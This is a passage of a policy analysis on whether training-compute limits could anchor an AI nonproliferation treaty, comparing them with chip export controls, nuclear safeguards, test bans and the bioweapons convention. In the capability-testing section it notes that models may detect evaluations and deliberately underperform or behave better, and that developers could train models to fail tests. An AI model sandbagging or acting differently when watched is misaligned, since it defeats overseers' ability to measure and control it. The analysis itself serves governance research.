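MIRI's figure has drawn similar criticism. Its method gave yearly gains ranging from about 2 times to about 30,000 times, depending on the level of ability, with a median of 16 and a weighted average near 60. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the results were too scattered for the method to be reliable, and that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were driving the results. The author reran the analysis without those models and got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The critic also attributed some of the apparent speed to benchmark tuning,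 but the critic's own forecast for the following year still implied a thirteenfold fall in compute.

Simple comparisons support an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves several-fold a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates a gain of two to five times a year from comparisons like this one. Amodei guessed about four times a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). At Ho's wider range of 2 to 50 times a year, sixteen H100s become enough between two and eleven years from now, which is too uncertain to be a good basis for choosing how long a treaty should last.

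Developers behind the frontier may not benefit from the full rate of progress, because laboratories keep some of their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes only a 7.5-fold gain over its whole sample period to improvements that the field shared. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Yet shared methods, private methods and the peculiarities of individual models together reduced the compute required for modest capability by a factor of up to 8,000. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that secrecy could slow low-budget developers substantially, but that they keep gaining unless shared progress stops altogether.

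### Followers arrive while leaders move on

Better efficiency helps the leaders as well as the followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less every year, so more actors can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance every year, so whoever has the largest budget can reach capabilities that nobody has seen before.

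Suppose a leader has 100 times a follower's compute, both budgets stay fixed, and each year both get three times as much out of the same budget. The follower then reaches each capability 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3) after the leader. If the yearly gain is tenfold, the delay is two years. Leaders have also been spending more. The *International AI Safety Report* puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. If the leader's compute grows at that rate while the follower's budget stays fixed, and the shared gain is threefold, the follower will be 5.7 years behind on a capability that the leader reaches a year from now.

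Heim and Pilz call this delay the critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Governments could use it to prepare, and the leaders could use their better models to find and fix software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Heim and Pilz doubt this would work in every field. In biology, for example, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model wouldn't help defenders much.

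A cap on training compute would narrow the gap between the leading developers and the rest. Leaders at the cap could no longer pull away by spending more, while developers below it could keep expanding until they reached it. A narrower gap is welcome if the main danger is what the leaders might build next, but less so if everyone else depends on the leaders for defence.

Some dangerous models may never come near a general limit. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. AlphaFold is a benign scientific tool, but they expect similar biological design tools could become important to weapons work.

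### Could a research ban keep the limit useful?

The best reply to the decay formula is that a ban on restricted research would lower g. Barnett, who works at MIRI, combines a training limit with such a ban. He thinks any restraint that had to last more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

A partly effective research ban would still help. The time until sixteen chips are enough is inversely proportional to ln g, so cutting g from 3 to 1.7 lengthens it from seven years to about fourteen. MIRI's treaty also includes a buffer, setting its limit below the level at which its drafters expect models to be dangerous. This buffer is much more useful if the research ban works, because a tenfold buffer lasts about two years at g = 3 but almost nine at g = 1.3.

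Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, and a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme might struggle to explain their absence. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments may keep inspectors out of classified research programmes, just as they may keep them out of military data centres. Banning only work on algorithms would also leave out improvements in training data. Epoch AI attributes much of the measured gain to these improvements, including text that stronger models write for weaker ones.

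AI systems that do research would be a bigger problem, because restricting human researchers would then achieve much less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what happens when AI contributes to its own improvement while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Progress can speed up AI research through two channels, by increasing the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research each unit of compute produces. For progress to keep accelerating, the return on each channel must exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles what that channel contributes.

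Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. His model omits the shortages of training and experiment compute that a cap would create, so it may overstate the risk under a cap. It still shows that g can change even when the number of chips is fixed.

The shortage of large training runs might itself slow research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares old and new designs at different scales. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a combined efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times for the Transformer and the later innovations studied. Most of that comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between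 model size and data. Researchers who couldn't train large models might never have learned how good these ideas were. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which likewise found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case by replacing the simple product of efficiency and compute with min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A equals T. If compute is capped at 10, capability cannot exceed 100 however good the algorithms become, whereas under the simple product it could rise without limit.

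How reassuring this is depends on the amount of compute involved. Gundlach's team ran experiments between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to larger scales. An H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP in a few seconds, and sixteen of them running for a year would reach 2 × 10^23, where the extrapolated gains are enormous. A cluster that is small by industry standards could therefore still exploit the big innovations of the past, though it might miss future ones that pay off only at 10^26 FLOP and above.

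*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have them. If a cap lasted for years, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

### What a training limit leaves out

A limit on training compute is based on the compute used to make a model, but a developer can later improve the model with little more. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Epoch AI cites an estimate that individual improvements made after the main training run usually help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. On tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the training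 compute.

Running a model for longer can also make it more capable without any more training compute. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on one attempt in ten, and a test program reliably recognises a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length and try repeatedly. Better tools have a similar effect. A model that can search files, run its own code and read the error messages will finish tasks that the same model can't finish in a plain chat window, and the software that provides these tools may take very little compute to write.

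Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but probably used less training compute. OpenAI has not published the amount used for either model. If GPT-5 did use less, a compute limit set between the two amounts would have allowed it while blocking the less capable GPT-4.5.

The compute count also depends on what the regulator includes. When a developer distils a large model (the teacher) into a small one, the usual practice is to count only the small model's training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Anyone who already has access to the teacher can make that saving, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A rule that counted both would be harder to evade, but also harder to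 apply when the teacher belongs to another company.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting inference too, by adding the weighted logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model's score would stay the same if its training compute fell a hundredfold and its inference compute rose a hundredfold. But inference happens later, on users' chips as well as the developer's, so nobody knows the total when the model is finished.

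Barnett notes that if dangerous results take an enormous amount of inference, only the owners of large clusters can produce them, and an authority might already be watching those clusters. This defense of training limits weakens as inference gets cheaper.

### Chips built to fit under the rule

A fixed limit would become less effective in these ways even if nobody tried to avoid it. Under American chip controls, companies have also designed around the limits.

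In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later offered the H800, a version of the H100 with a similarly slowed connection.

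Both chips were legal. The slower connection slows training when thousands of chips work on one model, but engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the rule's connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area so that sellers couldn't get round the limit with clusters of smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the new restrictions began. Its fast memory made it good at inference. In April 2025, the US government required a licence for the H20 too.

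This history supports both sides of the argument. Nvidia knew the threshold, so it could design a compliant chip almost at once, and buyers kept the chips it sold before the rule was revised. But the regulators learned from this and made their second rule harder to get around. Their task was easier because Nvidia published its specifications and sold its chips openly. A covert programme would do neither, and a developer can change a training run more easily than a manufacturer can redesign a chip.

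### Compute triggers in current law

Existing laws use training compute more modestly than a nonproliferation treaty would. Nothing in them forbids a model for exceeding the number.

| Rule | Trigger | Main consequences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
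| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which closes part of the gap left by counting only the original training run. *Beyond Training* points out that none of these rules imposes any duties related to inference.

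A threshold that only triggers duties such as reporting can be imprecise. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and if a dangerous model falls below it, the authorities can still act on other grounds. For example, the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. A ban leaves no such room for error, because each mistake either forbids something useful or permits what the ban is meant to prevent. Developers also have much more reason to design around a ban than around a reporting duty.

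A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because routine models cross it as spending grows, and capable models fall below it as efficiency improves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who has called hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is strongest against a threshold that nobody can change. The EU law requires the Commission to keep its criteria up to date, which helps if the Commission can act fast enough to keep up with these changes.

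Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the compute threshold will continue to matter because regulators can't examine every model in the world. European law also lets them classify a model by its capabilities, but they can use the compute figure to decide which models to examine. This worked well when a few companies led the field by building ever larger models, but it will work less well if more companies reach the frontier by other means.

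### Testing for the capability itself

An authority could test each model for the dangerous ability instead of using compute as a proxy. A model that completes a realistic cyberattack in a sealed test network clearly has the ability, however much compute went into it, but a failed test is much harder to interpret.

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent attempts at a task and it fails them all. They can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is one in 500, 300 straight failures are more likely than not, yet an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts would tighten the bound, but only for the prompts and tools that the testers used. Someone may later find a better prompt or write better tools that let the same weights succeed.

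Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and that nobody has a good way to translate a score into a level of risk. This makes it hard to draw a clear red line even when the measurements are accurate. Testers also need a trained or partly trained model, and by then the developer may already have the capability the rule was meant to prevent. Tests before release help prevent misuse by the public, but they do less to stop a developer or government that wants the model for itself.

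A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, or behave better than it would elsewhere. Either would make the result a poor guide to its behaviour in use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it thought it was being tested.

A developer could also cause the same result on purpose. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and cut their emissions only during them, and regulators took years to find out. An AI developer that knew the capability test could similarly train a model to fail it. As with the chip rule, publishing the test weakens the control because it gives developers something definite to design around.

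Testers can make a limit harder to evade by keeping the questions secret, working inside the company with access to the weights, and training a copy of the model on the dangerous task to see whether a hidden ability surfaces. They can also set the limit well below the level they fear, which makes a missed ability less dangerous but forbids more harmless models. All of this takes skilled people and a lot of time for each model, so regulators would still need a way to choose which models to test. If they choose by training compute, a capable model trained with less compute than the cutoff may never be tested.

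## How nuclear safeguards made a known threshold enforceable, and where they failed

The IAEA publishes the figures its inspectors use for roughly how much plutonium or uranium a bomb needs, and governments have known them for decades. Controls did not collapse as a result, mainly because the threshold is an amount of physical material. A government that knows it needs 8 kg of plutonium still has to obtain it, whereas a limit on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve.

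### What the inspectors count

The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, which the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and the agency counts uranium as highly enriched when it is at least 20% uranium-235. The amount is larger for material that needs more processing, such as 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or ten tonnes of natural uranium.

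These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, but a skilled designer could build a weapon with less material. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the figures by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium or 3 kg of uranium-235. Moore explains that the agency is unlikely to agree because halving the plutonium figure would take about twice as many inspections, and the agency is already short of money.

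A government that knew the inspectors' goal could therefore divert 6 kg, stay under it and perhaps have enough for a bomb. This gap is real but hardly grows. The agency's uranium figures are the same today as in its first glossary, from 1980.

Inspectors have other reasons to focus on material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. The weapon itself, however, can be built in small laboratories that outsiders would struggle to spot, according to Allison and Herzog (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

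### Balancing the books

Safeguards begin with stocktaking. For each part of a plant, the operator compares what the records show with what is physically there:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200, ships 150 and finds 546 at the end, its MUF is 4 kg. Where the material consists of separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. Liquids and powders never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

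Spent fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, so a plant that processes 100 tonnes of fuel a year handles about a tonne of plutonium, and a typical measurement error of 1% is 10 kg. If inspectors compare the plant's records with its measured stock once a year and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, a diversion has to reach about 29 kg, or 2.9 times the typical error, before they have a 90% chance of detecting it. That amount is more than three significant quantities.

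The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, similarly concluded that conventional accounting couldn't reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material a year from a plant processing much more than 100 tonnes a year. Japan was then building a plant at Rokkasho designed to process 800 tonnes a year. Cameras, seals and checks on a plant's layout make diversion harder, but the report found it very difficult to say by how much.

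Inspections also have to be frequent enough to detect a diversion in time. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives timeliness goals for detecting a diversion: one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. Longer times may apply where the agency has found no sign of secret activity.

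The agency based these goals loosely on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, that is only 7 to 10 days. A state that emptied a store the day after a monthly inspection could have the parts ready almost three weeks before the next one. It would still have to assemble the weapon, knowing that inspectors would soon find the store empty. Safeguards at declared sites therefore work mostly by deterrence, which depends on the state fearing the consequences of discovery.

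### Why the last step is short

For uranium, breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce one significant quantity at weapon grade, about 90% uranium-235, with the material and machines it has. Enrichment effort has a standard measure, the separative work unit (SWU). The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* gives the formula:

SWU = W·V(x_w) + P·V(x_p) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

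F, P and W are the kilograms of feed, product and waste (called tails), and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium takes 218 kg of feed and about 193 units of work if the tails are 0.3% uranium-235. Making it from uranium already enriched to 60% takes 1.75 kg of feed and about 2.2 units if the tails are 20% uranium-235.

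The table applies the formula to a hypothetical plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year. One significant quantity at 90% enrichment is about 28 kg of uranium.

| Starting material | Tails | Work per kg of 90% uranium | Time for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 0.3% | 193 | 13 months |
| 5% | 0.7% | 43 | 3 months |
| 20% | 5% | 9.4 | 19 days |
| 60% | 20% | 2.2 | 4 to 5 days |

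The table shows that uranium enrichment speeds up as it nears 90%, as AI is supposed to do near its goal, rather than advancing at a steady pace. Going from 0.7% to 20% covers less than a quarter of the distance to 90% but takes about 90% of the effort, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Enrichment removes unwanted atoms, and most of them go early. Natural uranium has about 140 unwanted atoms for every atom of uranium-235. That falls to 19 at 5% enrichment, four at 20%, and two for every three atoms of uranium-235 at 60%.

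The figures of 193 and 2.2 are not quite comparable because they assume different tails. An operator starting from 60% who stripped the waste down to 0.3% would need about 4.5 units per kilogram, still a tiny fraction of 193. A government that accumulates 60% uranium, as Iran began to do in 2021, has therefore done nearly all the enrichment for a bomb without making any weapon-grade material. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* adds that such a stock allows a secret plant to be smaller and easier to hide.

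Uranium enrichment accelerates predictably, unlike AI progress. Anyone who knows the formula, the size of the stockpile and the number of centrifuges can estimate how much warning remains. No comparable formula exists for an AI developer, whose methods improve at a very uncertain rate. AI can also help improve AI, whereas uranium enriched to 60% doesn't help anyone design a better centrifuge.

A trained model just below the capability threshold is something like a stock of partly enriched uranium. If a little fine-tuning is enough to cross the threshold, almost all the work is already done. Uranium can at least be locked up and measured, but once someone publishes a model's weights, anyone can get a copy.

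Nuclear breakout estimates also have limits. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes a case in which 6,000 units a year yield twelve significant quantities, or one a month, but warns that this assumes perfect performance. Iran Watch leaves out the time needed to build a secret plant and install its machines. NTI's *Nuclear 101* questions whether governments seeking a bomb would base real policy on such calculations, which become relevant only after a political decision to build one. Breakout time therefore measures how much warning others would get, but is little guide to whether anyone intends to break out.

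### A one-year margin in the 2015 Iran agreement

Negotiators can also work backwards from the warning time they want to the limits that would provide it. The United States and five other powers did this in their 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months and wanted it to be at least a year.

The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* lists four ways to measure an enrichment task: feed, separative work, number of centrifuges and electricity. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the feed, which inspectors can weigh, and the centrifuges, which they can count. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of the resulting compound (about 203 kg of uranium). For ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, the IR-1.

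A rough calculation shows how these limits lead to an estimate of about a year. With tails of 0.3%, 203 kg of 3.67% uranium yields 7.6 kg of 90% uranium, which takes 69 units per kilogram. The other 20.2 kg needed for one significant quantity would have to come from natural uranium, at 193 units per kilogram. The total is about 4,400 units. If each IR-1 does 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550, so enrichment would take just under a year. It would take 15 months if the machines ran at 0.7 units each, and ten and a half months if they ran at 1.0.

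Neither the limit on centrifuges nor the limit on enriched uranium would have been enough alone. With plenty of 3.67% uranium to start from, the 5,060 centrifuges Iran was allowed could produce a significant quantity in about five months. Iran sent around 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 and removed thousands of centrifuges.

The one-year breakout estimate for Iran applied only to sites the inspectors knew about. To make a hidden plant harder to supply, the agreement also had the IAEA monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the manufacture of centrifuge parts for 20. The calculations behind the limits held up, but they couldn't keep the parties in the agreement. Inspectors verified that Iran was keeping to the main limits until after the United States withdrew in 2018.

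### The programme next door

Accounting and breakout estimates both begin with what a state has declared, and Iraq showed that a declaration can leave out a great deal. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel at its research reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War, new inspections revealed a large secret weapons programme, some of it close to the buildings the IAEA had been visiting.

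One of Iraq's main methods of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and the United States later abandoned as inefficient. Much of the technical literature on it was public. Export controls aimed at modern centrifuges did little to stop a state willing to use an older, more wasteful process. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

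The inspectors had mostly been doing the job governments gave them, which was to check that nobody diverted material from known sites. The IAEA now distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete, because a state can account for every gram it has declared while running an undeclared plant elsewhere.

In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency began work on stronger measures, and in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which widened inspectors' access. States that accept the protocol also report on activities that involve no nuclear material. The agency can collect environmental samples to detect enrichment, which leaves traces that are hard to clean up. If it finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity anywhere in a state, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached this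 conclusion about a state in 1999.

The Additional Protocol makes secrecy harder, but inspectors still have to know where to look, and they rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. The protocol is also voluntary. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that it is in force in 140 states and that a careful, patient cheater is still likely to succeed. Before the protocol existed, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that inspectors may be able to prove a violation but can never prove that a state has none.

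Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest version of nuclear inspection, which combines full safeguards with the Additional Protocol. The weaker version that preceded it repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although others discovered these programmes, or governments abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. Neither record can include violations that nobody has noticed. Still, a finished nuclear arsenal is hard to keep secret for decades, so the absence of surprises is decent evidence that the record is accurate.

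Allison and Herzog observe that detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did after Iraq, while the technologies useful to a secret programme improve continuously. They measure the balance as P − D, where P is the ability to evade detection and D is the ability to detect. Using illustrative numbers, they start it at 20 − 50 = −30, in the inspectors' favour, and let P grow along a curve driven by AI while D rises in steps. Governments had years to strengthen nuclear inspections after Iraq because Iraq had not yet finished a bomb. If the first serious failure of AI controls produced a finished dangerous system, governments might not get the chance to strengthen those controls.

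### Arguing over 150 kilotons

Even a precise limit can be hard to enforce if the parties disagree about the measurement. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which from March 1976 would prohibit underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (roughly the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT). Each side would estimate the size of the other's tests from the shock waves that travelled through the ground.

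During the 1980s, American officials charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists thought the American estimates of the size of Soviet explosions were too high because they were based on experience at the Nevada test site. The rock beneath Nevada weakens shock waves more than the hard rock beneath the main Soviet site, so a Soviet explosion of the same size looked bigger on distant instruments.

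A small error in magnitude causes a large error in estimated yield. Seismologists relate magnitude m to yield Y, in kilotons, by an equation of the form m = a + b log₁₀ Y, where a depends on the geology. Suppose b is 0.8, and a is 0.3 higher at the Soviet site than in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada value for a Soviet test would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 355.

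The two governments had foreseen part of this problem. They had agreed not to count one or two slight, accidental breaches a year as violations, and to exchange data on past explosions and the geology of their test sites. But the exchange had to wait for ratification, which the dispute over verification delayed.

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear test on site, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. The American team buried a cable near the explosive. The shock wave crushed it from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortened gave an estimate of the yield that didn't depend on distant seismometers. The scientists could also use these results to correct seismic estimates. A new protocol allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it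 was signed. Baker finds no clear violation of any nuclear test ban.

The limit did less to restrain weapon design. The United States later deployed the W88, a warhead with a reported yield of about 475 kilotons, without ever testing it at full strength. Designers knew the limit and worked out how to gain enough confidence in the warhead from smaller explosions.

Rival governments could calibrate AI measurements in a similar way, by running the same capability tests on the same models and agreeing in advance how much error to tolerate. But they would first have to agree on what they were measuring, because an AI model's score, unlike an explosion's yield, has no single true value and varies with the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts.

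### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; nine have them today. Robichaud traces the warning to a secret study by Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had one by then. India and South Africa followed, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The other four never built any.

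The gap between forecast and outcome is a poor measure of the treaty's success, because the forecasts might have been wrong even without the treaty. Many forecasters assumed that a state able to build a bomb would do so. In 1960, when only three countries had the bomb, the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build one.

Technical difficulty slowed some programmes but cannot explain most of the restraint. Germany and Japan have had the skill and industry for decades, and Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge. The obstacle for most of them is political.

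The treaty's effect is hard to isolate. States that don't want nuclear weapons are the most willing to promise not to build them, so high compliance may partly reflect who joined. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China did not join until 1992, and several states with active weapons programmes also stayed out.

Alliances better explain why states went without nuclear weapons in the cases that worried the United States most. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. South Korea gave up a weapons programme in the 1970s, when American pressure put that protection at risk. Sweden had no such guarantee and still gave up its plans, so alliances cannot be the whole explanation either.

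Pressure and inspection probably worked best alongside alliances. India's test in 1974 prompted exporters to coordinate their rules, and treaty membership almost doubled to 91 states by 1975. Sanctions and the fear of attack gave states more reason to avoid secret programmes, and inspections made such programmes more likely to be discovered. Robichaud thinks a shared norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these. That explanation is the hardest to test, because a leader who obeys the norm behaves the same way as one who has no use for a bomb.

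### Does the record count for or against an AI treaty?

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the same history to argue against an AI version of the treaty. By its count, five states had nuclear weapons when the treaty came into force, and four more have acquired them since. It argues that American power did more than any treaty to limit the spread, because allies trusted the United States to defend them. Hostile or determined states such as North Korea and Pakistan built the weapons anyway. Washington cannot offer a similar guarantee for AI, it says. Chinese hackers have already used an openly available model against Taiwanese government websites, so no sensible leader would give up advanced cyber tools and hope that others would punish an attacker.

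The count needs correcting because Israel, by Robichaud's dating, built its first bomb in 1967, before the treaty existed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so their arsenals show that the treaty failed to recruit them, not that it failed to bind its members. Of today's nine nuclear states, only North Korea built a weapon after promising in the treaty not to. That is a good record among members, but an AI treaty would offer little comfort if important developers refused to join.

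Robichaud's earlier essay can be read as a reply to the Free Beacon article. He sees alliances, controls and pressure as reinforcing one another. An ally can give up the bomb more easily if inspectors are checking its neighbours, and a threat of sanctions is more credible if inspectors can supply evidence. If so, the treaty isn't useless just because American power was essential. Robichaud also points out that the regime took three decades to become strong, and advises against despair if the first AI rules look weak.

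The Free Beacon's most damaging argument concerns the American security guarantee. Japan gave up little by relying on American nuclear weapons, since it could still have nuclear electricity. A state that relied on another country's advanced AI might give up economic growth, scientific research and its own cyber defence. Shared access to the best systems could make up for some of those losses, but the owner could withdraw that access. Robichaud accepts that AI's civilian benefits make restraint harder, and that the nuclear taboo arose only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did.

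Baker is more optimistic about inspection specifically. He considers training runs that use thousands of specialised chips with built-in checking mechanisms, and concludes that the main difficulties could be reduced to ones governments managed in nuclear arms control. This would take preparation, including ways to verify hardware without exposing commercial or military secrets, and a limited inspection system that governments could strengthen later. His conclusion doesn't extend to dangerous work that needs only a few chips.

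AI shares some of the features that made nuclear controls workable, but it lacks several of the most useful ones:

| Nuclear feature | Does AI share it? | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce physical input | Yes, for large training runs | Governments can restrict and inspect chips, but a given capability needs fewer of them each year |
| An inventory that inspectors can check | Yes | Chips are separate items, so a count should balance exactly, unlike liquid plutonium |
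| A threshold that stays put | No | Significant quantities have lasted for decades; a compute limit goes out of date in a few years |
| An input that reveals its use | Mostly no | Samples can show how far a plant has enriched uranium; the same chip can run permitted or forbidden work |
| A predictable breakout time | No | No formula converts chips and staff into months of warning |
| A further step after getting the key input | For chips, yes; for a trained model, barely | Uranium still has to become a bomb, but a dangerous model is ready to run |
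| A stock that an authority can remove | For chips, yes; for copied weights, no | Iran could ship its uranium abroad, but nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy of a file |
| Cheap restraint | No | Most states lose little without a bomb; giving up advanced AI could cost them a great deal |

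## What happened to a ban on biological weapons that had no threshold and no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lacks the two things that made nuclear limits enforceable, which are inspectors and a threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors look for. Its members, now more than 180 states, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also promise not to make weapons to deliver them.

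The treaty mentions quantities but sets no figures, so the size of a stock matters only as evidence of what its owner intends. The same bacteria may be legal in a vaccine factory and illegal in a weapons plant. The drafters had good reasons to forbid a purpose rather than an amount. Doctors need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines and treatments, and armies need them to test masks and detectors. Making biological weapons takes largely the same equipment and skills as making ordinary drugs. Limiting stocks, or tracking them as plutonium is tracked, would also achieve little, because microbes reproduce. Twenty doublings multiply any amount about a million times, so a government could keep a tiny legal sample and grow the rest when it wanted a weapon.

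An inspector in a biological plant therefore has to judge intentions from weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that one plant in 100 secretly makes weapons, and that inspectors find more production capacity than a plant seems to need at 90% of the weapons plants and 60% of the innocent ones. Finding excess capacity then raises the probability of guilt from 1% to only 1.5%. Traces of weapon-grade uranium at a civilian nuclear site are much stronger evidence. If they turn up at 90% of guilty sites and one innocent site in 1,000, finding them raises the probability of guilt from 1% to about 90%.

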